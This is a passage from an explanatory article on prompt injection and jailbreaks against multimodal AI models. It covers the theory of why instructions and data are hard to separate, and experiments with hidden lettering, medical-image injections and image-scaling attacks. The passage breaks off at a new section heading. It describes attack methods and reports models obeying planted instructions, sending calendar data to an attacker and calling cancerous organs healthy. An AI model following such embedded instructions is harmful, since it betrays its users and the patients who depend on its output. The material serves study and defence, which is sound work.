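# Prompt injection and psychological manipulation of multimodal AI models

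## What prompt injection is and how a multimodal model reads its input

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in an AI model's input so that the model follows them instead of those of its developer or user. The earliest attacks used typed text. Many current models are multimodal, meaning they take images and sound as well as text, so an attacker can also put the instructions in a picture or a recording.

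In October 2023, when image uploads to OpenAI's GPT-4 were new, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced a screenshot of a simple attack, shared by Meet Patel, in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*. A user asks the model to describe a white picture with black lettering that tells it to stop describing the picture and say hello, and the model says hello. This attack was harmless and its text was visible, but the post also included worse examples. Riley Goodside used off-white letters on a white background, so that a person sees a blank square while the model reads and follows the instructions. Johann Rehberger's picture got the model to send a summary of the user's earlier conversation to a server he controlled.

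### Who attacks whom

The model in Patel's screenshot received two sets of instructions and followed the wrong one. Calling it wrong assumes a ranking of sources, which *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of research on prompt injection, provides. It writes a model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the application developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is whatever else the model reads, such as web pages, retrieved documents and tool output. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on. Direct prompt injection puts the attacker's text into u, while indirect prompt injection puts it into d.

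In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who overrides the developer's instructions. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes an early example. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered any tweet about remote work, and people wrote instructions into their tweets that made the bot issue threats against the president. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. The attacker is a third party who plants text in something the user's model will read, and who may never touch the application. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this scales well, because one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

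Pictures make it harder to tell direct injection from indirect. When someone uploads a picture they found online and it contains a stranger's instructions, the injection looks direct because it arrives in the user's own message. But the user is the victim, and that seems a better test than where the instructions appear, so the injection is indirect. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) classifies a textual version the same way, in which a user copies a passage containing an attacker's instructions from the attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot.

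A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do something it was safety-trained to refuse. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes, the attacker is typically the user, as in a direct injection, which is one reason people confuse the two. The difference is that a direct injection overrides the developer's instructions rather than the model's safety training. If a shop's chatbot has instructions to discuss only orders and a customer talks it into writing a poem, that is a direct injection but not a jailbreak, since safety training does not forbid poems. Using role-play to get dangerous advice from a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not a direct injection, because there are no developer's instructions to override.

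One attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) separates the terms by the attacker's objective but notes that they often compound in practice. Brodt and colleagues treat them as consecutive steps. The injection gets the attacker's instructions into the model's input, and the attacker needs a jailbreak only if the model would otherwise refuse to carry them out. That condition matters most for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser, email or code. Agents routinely forward emails, so an attacker who wants one forwarded may not need a jailbreak.

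In January 2024 Willison objected that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) instead lists jailbreaks and direct prompt injections side by side under direct prompting attacks.

Cognitive hacking, as applied to AI models, means manipulating a model through its learned responses to social cues, context or puzzles. The term covers any attacker who uses this method, whether a user trying to jailbreak a model through persuasion or a stranger writing a persuasive email for somebody else's agent to read.

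### Where the terms came from

"Cognitive hacking" is the oldest of these phrases and originally had nothing to do with attacking models. It comes from a 2002 magazine article, *Cognitive hacking*, which opened with a stock-market hoax. On 25 August 2000, a false press release announced that Emulex, a maker of server and storage equipment, was revising its earnings from a gain to a loss. A later book chapter by Cybenko, Giani and Thompson (2003), also titled *Cognitive Hacking*, reports that the shares fell from $113 to $43 before trading stopped an hour later, and recovered almost entirely by the end of the day. The chapter defines cognitive hacking as an attack that "relies on changing human users' perceptions and corresponding behaviors", in contrast to an "autonomous" attack, which runs entirely inside computers and networks.

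Under that scheme, persuading an AI agent to leak a file with no human in the loop would be an autonomous attack, the opposite of a cognitive one. In the newer usage, the target of the deception is the model rather than a human such as the investor. A single incident can fit both senses, though. Greshake and colleagues warned that an attacker who controls a search chatbot could make it give its user false summaries in a confident tone, which would again target a human's perceptions.

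The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. On 11 September, Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was told to translate a sentence into French and instead followed the instructions in the sentence. Willison proposed the name the next day. A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, and the company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection", but Willison popularised the term. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless program builds a database query by adding a visitor's text to its own commands, and if the visitor types commands, the database runs those too. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but said in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture,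 in which instructions and data arrive in a single stream.

Until early 2023, most discussion assumed that the person typing was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues studied attacks by someone else and coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for them. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and they found that it would follow instructions in text on the page that was invisible to the user. They also suggested that attackers could hide instructions in pictures, and the GPT-4V examples from October 2023 confirmed this.

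The term has since spread to almost any attack on an application that uses a language model, and Brodt and colleagues call it a "catch-all label". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison regretted that many people now think it means tricking a model into doing something embarrassing, which Willison calls jailbreaking.

### How a picture becomes part of the prompt

A language model works on tokens rather than letters or pixels. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 250,000 entries in the Qwen team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026)), and the model represents each one by an embedding, a list of numbers. To show the model a picture, the system has to turn the picture into lists of numbers of the same kind. The typical design has a vision encoder, a projection and the language model.

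The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, or patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of network that language models also use, then lets every patch draw on the others. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, the resulting "visual tokens" capture both local detail and the structure of the whole scene. They do not yet fit the language model, because the encoder has its own embedding space, usually with lists of a different length. The projection, which the system learns in training, maps them across. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, write the steps as follows, with x_v for the picture and x_p for the user's text:

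- t_v = f_vis(x_v): the encoder turns the picture into visual tokens.
- e_v = f_w(t_v): the projection maps the visual tokens into the language model's space.
- e = [e_v; e_p]: the system joins them to e_p, the embeddings of the user's text, in one sequence.

The semicolon means only that one list follows the other. From this sequence the model produces its answer y one token at a time:

P(y | x_p, x_v) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x_p, x_v)

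At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the answer so far. These probabilities always depend on both the picture and the text. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-4V, but if it works this way, the typed request and the lettering in Patel's picture both influenced the choice of the first word.

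Gemma 3, an open model from Google, takes pictures of 896 × 896 pixels. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its encoder divides each picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 × 56 pixels. If the user types a request of ten tokens, the picture fills 256 of the 266 positions in the sequence, leaving aside any system prompt. For the newer Gemma 4, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a maximum of 70 to 1,120 tokens per picture, depending on the setting. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a related model for search and comparison, places image and sound tokens among the text wherever they occur in the input, so a picture need not come first.

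The words in Patel's picture stay inside the visual tokens as patterns of numbers and never become text tokens. A check on the typed text alone would therefore find only an innocent request to describe a picture. The model can use the words in the picture because its developers fine-tuned it on pairs of images and texts to follow multimodal instructions, a step that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes. It uses the same skill to read a street sign for a tourist and to read an attacker's instruction, so a developer can hardly remove one ability and keep the other.

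A multimodal model takes in text as discrete tokens, so each position contains one vocabulary entry or another with nothing in between. Image and sound embeddings are continuous, so brightening a pixel slightly changes the image's embedding slightly. *Sema* (2026) notes that it is a common misconception that these models take in everything as discrete tokens. An attacker can exploit this continuity with a perturbation, a small change to an image or sound computed to alter the model's output. A perturbation does not have to spell anything, and a person may not notice it. The formal definition in *SoK* treats the injected content as a string of vocabulary tokens, so it covers a hidden sentence in a web page but would need widening to cover a pattern of altered pixels.

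### Sound, and models that fuse earlier

Models process sound in a similar way. *Qwen3.8-Omni* converts a recording into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time, measuring a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder compresses the chart into embeddings, and a projection maps these into the language model's space. The system then arranges them in time order with any video frames.

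Models differ in how finely they divide audio. In *OmniVinci* (2025), 30 seconds of audio become 750 embeddings, or 25 a second. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes one embedding for roughly every 160 milliseconds, or about six a second. Some voice assistants instead run a separate speech recogniser first, so the language model receives only a transcript. A spoken instruction can still reach the model as text.

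Other designs bring the modalities together sooner. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model trained first on discrete tokens for text, vision and audio, with continuous encoders added afterwards. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) examined it and another such model, Inkling-Small, and found that the early layers of the language model take over the encoder's work. For speech, the match with phonetic content peaked at layer 8 in Gemma and layer 7 in Inkling-Small, and the match with whole words peaked at layer 9 in both. With or without a separate encoder, instructions, pictures and speech end up in the same network.

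### Access, transfer and how to count success

An attacker's method depends on how much of the model they can see. In a white-box attack, they have the model's internals, such as its weights, and can calculate how changing each pixel would shift the output. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and see the outputs, like any customer. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. They also describe a range of "gray-box" attacks in between, such as those where the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

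An attack transfers when it is built on one model and also works against another. Transfer connects white-box and black-box attacks, because an attacker who cannot see inside a commercial model can compute a perturbation on a public model and try the result on the commercial one. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker works offline on public models and submits only the finished picture to the target. Attackers can therefore use any model with published weights to develop attacks on closed models, although how well those attacks transfer has to be tested by experiment.

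A language model may follow an injected instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. Brodt and colleagues count this among the differences from SQL injection, where the outcome is deterministic. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches their goal. In *SoK*, a fixed judge compares the model's response with the attacker's objective and returns yes or no. The result depends on how the tester words the objective. If an agent drafts the email and then stops to ask the user, the attack fails under the objective "the agent sends the file" but succeeds under "the agent starts to comply".

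The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Suppose a tester makes 10 attempts in each of 20 scenarios, and 10 of the 200 attempts succeed, each in a different scenario. The rate per attempt is 10/200, or 5%. The rate per scenario, which counts any scenario where at least one attempt succeeded, is 10/20, or 50%. If all ten successes had been in the same scenario, the rate per scenario would be 1/20, or 5%, the same as the rate per attempt.

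An attack is more likely to succeed at least once the more times it is tried. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 5%, that is about 40% after ten attempts and over 99% after a hundred. Results from attack contests, where many people try the same scenario, can therefore look mild or alarming depending on how many attempts are counted. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, and attempts at a hard one tend to fail together, so plain repetition usually achieves less than the formula predicts. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence or model, can achieve more.

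The rate per attempt is the relevant number for a user who uploads one suspicious picture. A developer whose product faces attackers with unlimited retries needs the rate per scenario and the number of attempts it is based on.

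## Why instructions and data are hard to separate in theory

A language model receives instructions and data in the same form. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents this as F(p‖d). An application appends the data d to a prompt p that describes the task, then runs the model F on the joined string.

Developers try to mark where the data begins, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a detailed four-step argument that nothing in the sequence enforces this boundary.

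1. The model uses one lookup table for all text, so the word "delete" has the same embedding in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's email. Across three tokenizers, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also turned up in ordinary user messages.
2. The model also encodes each token's position, but a position is a place in the sequence and not an author. A model can learn that the opening tokens usually come from the developer, which is a habit and not a rule.
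3. The markers that separate instructions from data are usually tokens too, and an attacker may be able to type them. An application can strip out forgeries, but the model still has to have learned to respect the real ones.
4. Attention, the operation by which each position draws on the others, mixes everything together.

The fourth step matters most. Before the model chooses its next token or action, it computes a weighted sum over the positions it has read:

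h = Σ_{j in T} aⱼvⱼ + Σ_{j in U} aⱼvⱼ

Here T is the set of trusted positions, U is the set of untrusted positions, vⱼ is the content at position j, and aⱼ is the weight the model gives that content. The stranger's email would have no influence only if the second sum were zero, but then the model could not summarise the email at all. Training can produce a model that uses the email's facts and mostly ignores its instructions, but nothing in the design guarantees this.

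An image changes only the first step. It passes through its own encoder, so the system knows which positions hold visual tokens, but those tokens then enter the same sum as the text tokens. Knowing their positions also doesn't tell the system who wrote the words in the image. A user might photograph a handwritten to-do list and ask an agent to work through it, and a rule against following instructions in images would block this legitimate use.

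### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

The fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which is sent separately from the visitor's text. The query has a blank where the text will go, and the database works out what the commands are before it fills in the blank. If a visitor types a command into the name field, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name. This works for any text because the database doesn't look for commands in it.

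David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the agency's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent to the remedy for SQL injection. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so there is no point at which the commands are fixed and data can be added safely. In the post's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. The CV has to influence the score, and the hidden line influences it through the same process.

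David C would rather class the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. David C therefore recommends limiting what the system can do when the model is fooled, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

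Pant and colleagues prefer to compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, in which an attacker writes data into memory and the processor runs it as code. Containing buffer overflows took about three decades of layered defences. David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection and separates both from prompt injection, because a processor can tag memory by its purpose and enforce the tag. But they agree on the main point, that a guarantee has to come from something other than the model's learned behaviour.

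Such a boundary is conceivable. Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of system from their result: those that process trusted and untrusted content in separate encoders with a restricted connection, those that block attention from untrusted positions into the computation that controls actions, and those where an external program decides which actions to allow. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists similar proposals and says the challenge is to make labels on content effective "rather than merely decorative". Pant and colleagues also exempt ASIDE, a 2025 design that gives the same word a different embedding depending on whether it is part of an instruction or data. Exempting ASIDE seems too generous. An attacker can't forge its mark, but the later layers still have to learn what the mark means, so it is more like an excellent label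 than a boundary.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can build a practical model that provably separates instructions from data. It adds that even with such a model, hostile data could still corrupt what an agent does. For example, if a web page gives the attacker's account number as the shop's, an agent asked to pay the shop will pay the attacker, even if it follows only its user's instructions.

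### Two causes of safety failure

The single-sequence argument explains how a stranger's instruction can take effect, but not why a model would carry out a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as the two causes.

Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives conflict when an attacker writes a request that the model can refuse only by scoring badly on the other two, for instance by adding innocent-looking conditions that no normal refusal could meet. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself. The method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewarded the answers people preferred but also penalised the model for drifting too far from the original text predictor. Developers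 therefore had to trade safety against prediction throughout training, and a bigger model or more data does not remove that trade-off.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when safety training covers much less than the enormous range of text a model learned from beforehand. This leaves the model with abilities in areas where it was never taught to refuse. Scale can make this worse. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand requests in a certain text encoding, which protected it, while GPT-4 could read them and answered some of the harmful ones. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

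Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence for their two hypotheses. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published how they trained the models, so the researchers could only build attacks based on the hypotheses and see whether the attacks worked. Their controls included reversing the conditions that were supposed to set the objectives against each other, which stopped the attack from working.

### Pictures and speech as gaps in coverage

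If developers do most of their safety training on text, mismatched generalisation predicts that models will refuse less often when the same request involves an image. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 972 unsafe requests, each in a text version and a version that combined text with an image. GPT-5.4-mini refused 83.02% of the text versions and 57.00% of the versions with images. Gemini 3 Flash refused 69.03% and 46.91%, and the average refusal rate across four open models fell by 31.61 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also compared the two versions of each unsafe request, and each model judged the intent to be the same in at least 97% of cases, which suggests that the refusal rates didn't fall because the versions with images were vaguer.

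In the open models, Zhang and colleagues also found a threshold in the internal representations beyond which the models tend to refuse. Unsafe text requests landed beyond it, but most of the picture versions fell short. When the researchers artificially pushed the representation of a picture request over the threshold, the models refused, even if the request was harmless. So the models still had a tendency to refuse after vision was added, but unsafe pictures mostly failed to trigger it. This fault is milder than a complete absence of safety training, and probably easier to repair.

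Results for speech are less uniform. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, as long as nobody was attempting a jailbreak. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of these requests in English text and 92.1% in clean audio. But it leaked 23.9% of secrets such as account numbers when the request was typed and 77.7% when it was spoken.

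The gap was wider where only the sound revealed the risk. Models often failed to respond appropriately to information in sound that they could handle in text. In one test, a child's voice asked for something suitable for an adult, such as how to use a power drill, and GPT-4o-Audio answered every request as if an adult had asked. When Wang and colleagues added a written note that the speaker was a child, the best of three text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

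*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real voices in five languages and found a split between proprietary and open models. The three proprietary models each gave unsafe answers at most 3.1% of the time, while the worst open model, Voxtral, did so 21.9% of the time. In most of the open models, harmful or borderline answers became more common when the researchers attached an irrelevant recording to a typed request, and more common still when the harmful part was spoken. This result fits mismatched generalisation well, because a recording of silence adds nothing to the meaning of a request but takes the input further from the text on which safety training concentrates. The exception was Qwen3-Omni, which Wang and colleagues also tested, so the choice of models may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

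Savoldi and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found that only 11 came with a safety evaluation that specified the languages tested. The others may still have had safety training, but outsiders have little reason to assume that speech received the same care as text.

### A proof that some prompt will work

Better coverage would narrow these gaps. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training could ever close them completely, and proved that under certain assumptions it cannot. They treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

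P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes α small. A score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) measures the behaviour in each sentence. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The weight α is greater than zero, so training has suppressed the bad behaviour without removing it.
- The bad component scores at most γ on average, where γ is negative, whatever text comes before.
- The components stay distinguishable. On text drawn from P₋, each further sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by an average log ratio greater than β.

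Then for any small ε there is a prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences that lowers the model's average score below γ + ε, so the model behaves almost as badly as its bad component.

The proof depends on how a prompt changes the weights. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing from the bad component are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

A sentence typical of the bad component multiplies these odds by roughly e^β. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at between 18 and 30, and β at between 5 and 20. With values of 20 and 5, the bad component starts with a weight of about two in a billion, and each sentence multiplies its odds by about 148. The odds are even after four sentences and 148 to 1 in its favour after five. The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer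 adds less than a sentence and a half. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour helps more, because the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the system prompt's length.

These estimates are rough. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy fine-tuned to misbehave as a stand-in for P₋. Text from that copy still made Llama 2 13B Chat misbehave within a few sentences. The theorem also applies only to a model with no outside check on its input or output.

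The third assumption is the most open to challenge. It assumes, in effect, that the model has not learned to separate other people's words from its own. The odds move only if the model treats the attacker's text as evidence about how it will itself behave. If the model has learned that hostile text in a user's message reveals nothing about its own replies, both components would assign that text about the same probability. The ratio would then stay near 1, and the attacker's text would have no effect, however long it was.

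In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved that a filter that rewrites prompts before they reach the model cannot have three properties at once: similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts pass through unchanged, and every output is safe. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The proof involves gradually changing a safe prompt into an unsafe one. The filter must leave every prompt unchanged up to the point where the risk reaches the threshold, and because similar prompts must get similar rewrites, it must leave the prompt at the threshold unchanged too.

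This result is narrower than it sounds. The theorem guarantees only a borderline failure, and clearly unsafe prompts get through only if the risk rises steeply enough beyond the threshold. The theorem assumes gradual change, so it does not cover a filter that blocks suspicious prompts outright. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, changes to the model's design and checks on its output. The assumption of gradual change suits pictures, whose pixels can vary almost smoothly, better than it suits words.

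### Whether a model can learn the difference

The best reply to all this is that a guarantee is more than anyone needs. A model could learn to tell its developer's instructions from a stranger's so reliably that failures become too rare to matter. Pant and colleagues supply a formula for the best it could do. If trusted and untrusted content are equally common, the lowest possible error in guessing the source of an internal representation is

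error = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of content produce identical distributions of representations to 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. With a TV of 0 the model can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. With a TV of 0.998 it is wrong once in a thousand.

Instructions and data certainly overlap to some extent at the level of isolated words, because the same word always has the same embedding. But a model processes words in context through many layers, and Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions still overlap after this processing. They measured the distance between instructions and data inside Llama 3.1 8B and found that it peaked in the early-middle layers and then declined. However, their measure can take the same values whether or not the distributions overlap, so the assumption remains unproved.

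The rest of their proof relies on there being infinitely many ways to phrase or encode the same content. Training covers finitely many, so good behaviour on those doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the others. That is correct, but the proof then concludes that the model fails on one of the others. This doesn't follow, because a model may well behave correctly on phrasings it wasn't trained on. In their own test, two small open models refused the harmful request in all five attacks.

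Other results favour the reply. Zhang and colleagues retrained four open models so that unsafe pictures fell beyond the refusal threshold, which raised the average refusal rate to 99% while reducing usefulness by less than 2%. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that a pattern of refusal learned from text carries over to images and video, though how well varies by model. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a safety classifier whose F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, was 79.4 on kinds of input missing from its training and 81.8 on familiar ones.

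However, all three concern recognising harmful content, and an injected instruction to forward an email is an attack only because of who wrote it. A model that is excellent at spotting harm could still be poor at telling sources apart. Wang and colleagues found that refusals dropped sharply when an unsafe instruction came from a tool's output instead of the user. Pant and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Zverev and colleagues in which no model separated instructions from data well, and fine-tuning did not substantially help. Developers now train models to rank instructions by source, so newer models may do better.

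Theory cannot show how much better. It shows that failures remain possible in any system that relies on learned behaviour alone, but that is equally consistent with an error rate of one in ten and one in a billion. Distinguishing between these would require knowing TV for a real model facing a real attacker, and α for a behaviour its developers have tried to remove, and nobody can yet measure either directly. An average would not be enough anyway, because attackers look for the inputs on which a model does worst. Experiments are needed to measure how often they find them.

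## Experiments with written and spoken instructions hidden in images and sound

The simplest attacks on a multimodal model use ordinary words, placed where the model will read or hear them and a person may not. The weakness they exploit predates chatbots that accept pictures. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported it in CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies a picture by scoring it against a list of written labels. Given a photograph of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written across it eight times, CLIP scored "iPod" at 95.5% and "meerkat" at 0.2%. CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

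OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls these typographic attacks and traces them to the way CLIP represents concepts. Some of CLIP's units respond to an idea in any form. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, so dollar signs on a picture of a dog could make CLIP label the dog a piggy bank. CLIP also had to choose from a fixed list of labels. The attack became much weaker when people reworded the list to allow for an apple with a piece of paper on it, so CLIP had probably detected both the apple and the note.

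CLIP cannot follow instructions, and the note on the apple was only a false label. Later models can follow instructions written in an image. An attacker can therefore use text in an image to mislabel its contents or to tell the model to do something else, and researchers have tested both.

### Lettering that blends into a photograph

One way to hide an instruction is to write it in a colour close to the background, as Goodside did with off-white letters on white. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on everyday photographs and measured how hiding the text affected the attack's success. Their program divided each photograph into regions, picked a large plain one, such as a stretch of pavement, and wrote the instruction there. The instruction told GPT-4 Turbo to output a fixed phrase and not describe the picture. They counted an attempt as successful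 if the model produced the phrase.

Twelve different wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time when written in bright purple, easy-to-see letters. Shrinking the letters cut the success rate sharply. Of the five small sizes tested, the largest worked in 303 of 800 attempts and the smallest never worked.

They then matched the colour of the letters to the background in three ways. Blending the text into the photograph pixel by pixel hid it best, but the model often failed to detect it, and the success rate never passed 10%. Matching each letter to the patch behind it reached 25% at most. Using a single colour for the whole text left the letters more distinct and reached 41%. A change of wording raised that to 64%, the best result for hidden text. The attacker faces this trade-off because the person and the model view the same picture, so making the text harder for one to see tends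 to make it harder for the other.

The 64% is a rate per attempt, and the conditions favoured the attacker. Nagaraja and colleagues sent each picture without a user request, so the hidden text had no competing instruction to override. They expect the method to work on other models but tested only one, which was already old by March 2026. They report no test of whether people noticed the lettering, so calling it "hidden" is their own judgement.

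*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on a more realistic task. The researchers took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a structured report. The injected text told the model to name the organ but call it healthy. This text appeared in the typed request, in the image itself, or in another image sent just before. Text in images was large and clear, faint, or tiny. The researchers ran 594 attacks in total.

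| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate in the last column is roughly the second column of percentages minus the first, so it leaves out lesions the model would have missed anyway. This is reasonable, but it can understate the attack's effect. GPT-4o found 78% of lesions without the attack, and the attack lowered that by 67 percentage points. If the injected text never helped it find a lesion, the attack made GPT-4o miss about 86% of the lesions it would otherwise have reported. The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 48%.

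Faint and tiny text did about as much harm as large, clear text with GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text did much less harm with the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of lesions when the text was clear and 14% when it was faint, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% and 33%. The simplest explanation is that these two models often could not read the faint text, though the experiment cannot rule out that they read it and ignored it. If they could not read it, models that read images better would be more vulnerable, much as GPT-4 was vulnerable to attacks in a text encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand.

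Safety training did not prevent these attacks, probably because a sentence calling an organ healthy does not look dangerous. Telling the models to answer ethically cut the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly help the other three models.

To carry out this attack in a hospital, someone would need to alter the image or the request before it reached the model. Clusmann and colleagues suggest they could do this through an outside imaging provider, an unprotected disk or a malicious browser extension. Schneider (2026), in *Multimodal prompt injection*, a practitioner's survey of the field, points out that the same failure could happen by accident if a model mistook a handwritten note or a watermark on a medical image for an instruction.

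Jailbreakers also put text in images. Schneider describes FigStep, an attack in which a user submits a forbidden request as an image of the written words. Models that refuse the typed request often answer the image. *MMAligner* likewise reports lower refusal rates for images. OpenAI responded by extracting the text from images and applying its usual filters to it, but a later version of FigStep got past this check.

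### Pictures that change when the system shrinks them

Many applications shrink a large picture before they pass it to the model. The security company Trail of Bits used this step in an attack in which the user and the model see different pictures. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) explains the principle with the example of copying the pattern on a moving ribbon by sampling it at regular intervals. If the pattern changes faster than you can sample it, your copy can look completely different from the ribbon.

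Shrinking a picture is a form of sampling. Suppose a system reduces a picture from 3,584 pixels on a side to 896, the size that Gemma 3 takes, by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction. The model then receives only one pixel in sixteen. An attacker who controls those pixels can choose the picture the model receives while changing little of what the user sees. Real systems often compute each new pixel as a weighted average of neighbouring original pixels, which makes the attacker's calculation harder but not impossible.

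In the main demonstration, a user gave an ordinary-looking picture to the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The shrunken version contained written instructions, and the assistant followed them and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack also worked because the assistant was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, and the default configuration approved every action without asking the user.

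Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI Studio and an agent called Genspark. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the original picture instead of the smaller one the model received, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong picture.

This removes the trade-off that limited Nagaraja and colleagues. The lettering can be large and clear in the shrunken picture because no person will see it there. A filter that looks for text in the original picture will miss it, just as the user does. The attacker needs to know how each system shrinks pictures, since the methods differ, and the company's researchers had to work this out for each target by sending it test patterns. They showed that the attack works on several commercial products but give no success rates.

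The company advises developers to limit upload sizes so that images don't need shrinking, or at least to show users the picture the model will get. A talk of the same title at Black Hat Europe (2025), a security conference, lists audio transformations among other preprocessing steps that could create the same gap. In principle, any step that changes the input after the user has checked it could have this effect.

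### Instructions that appear only when the model works them out

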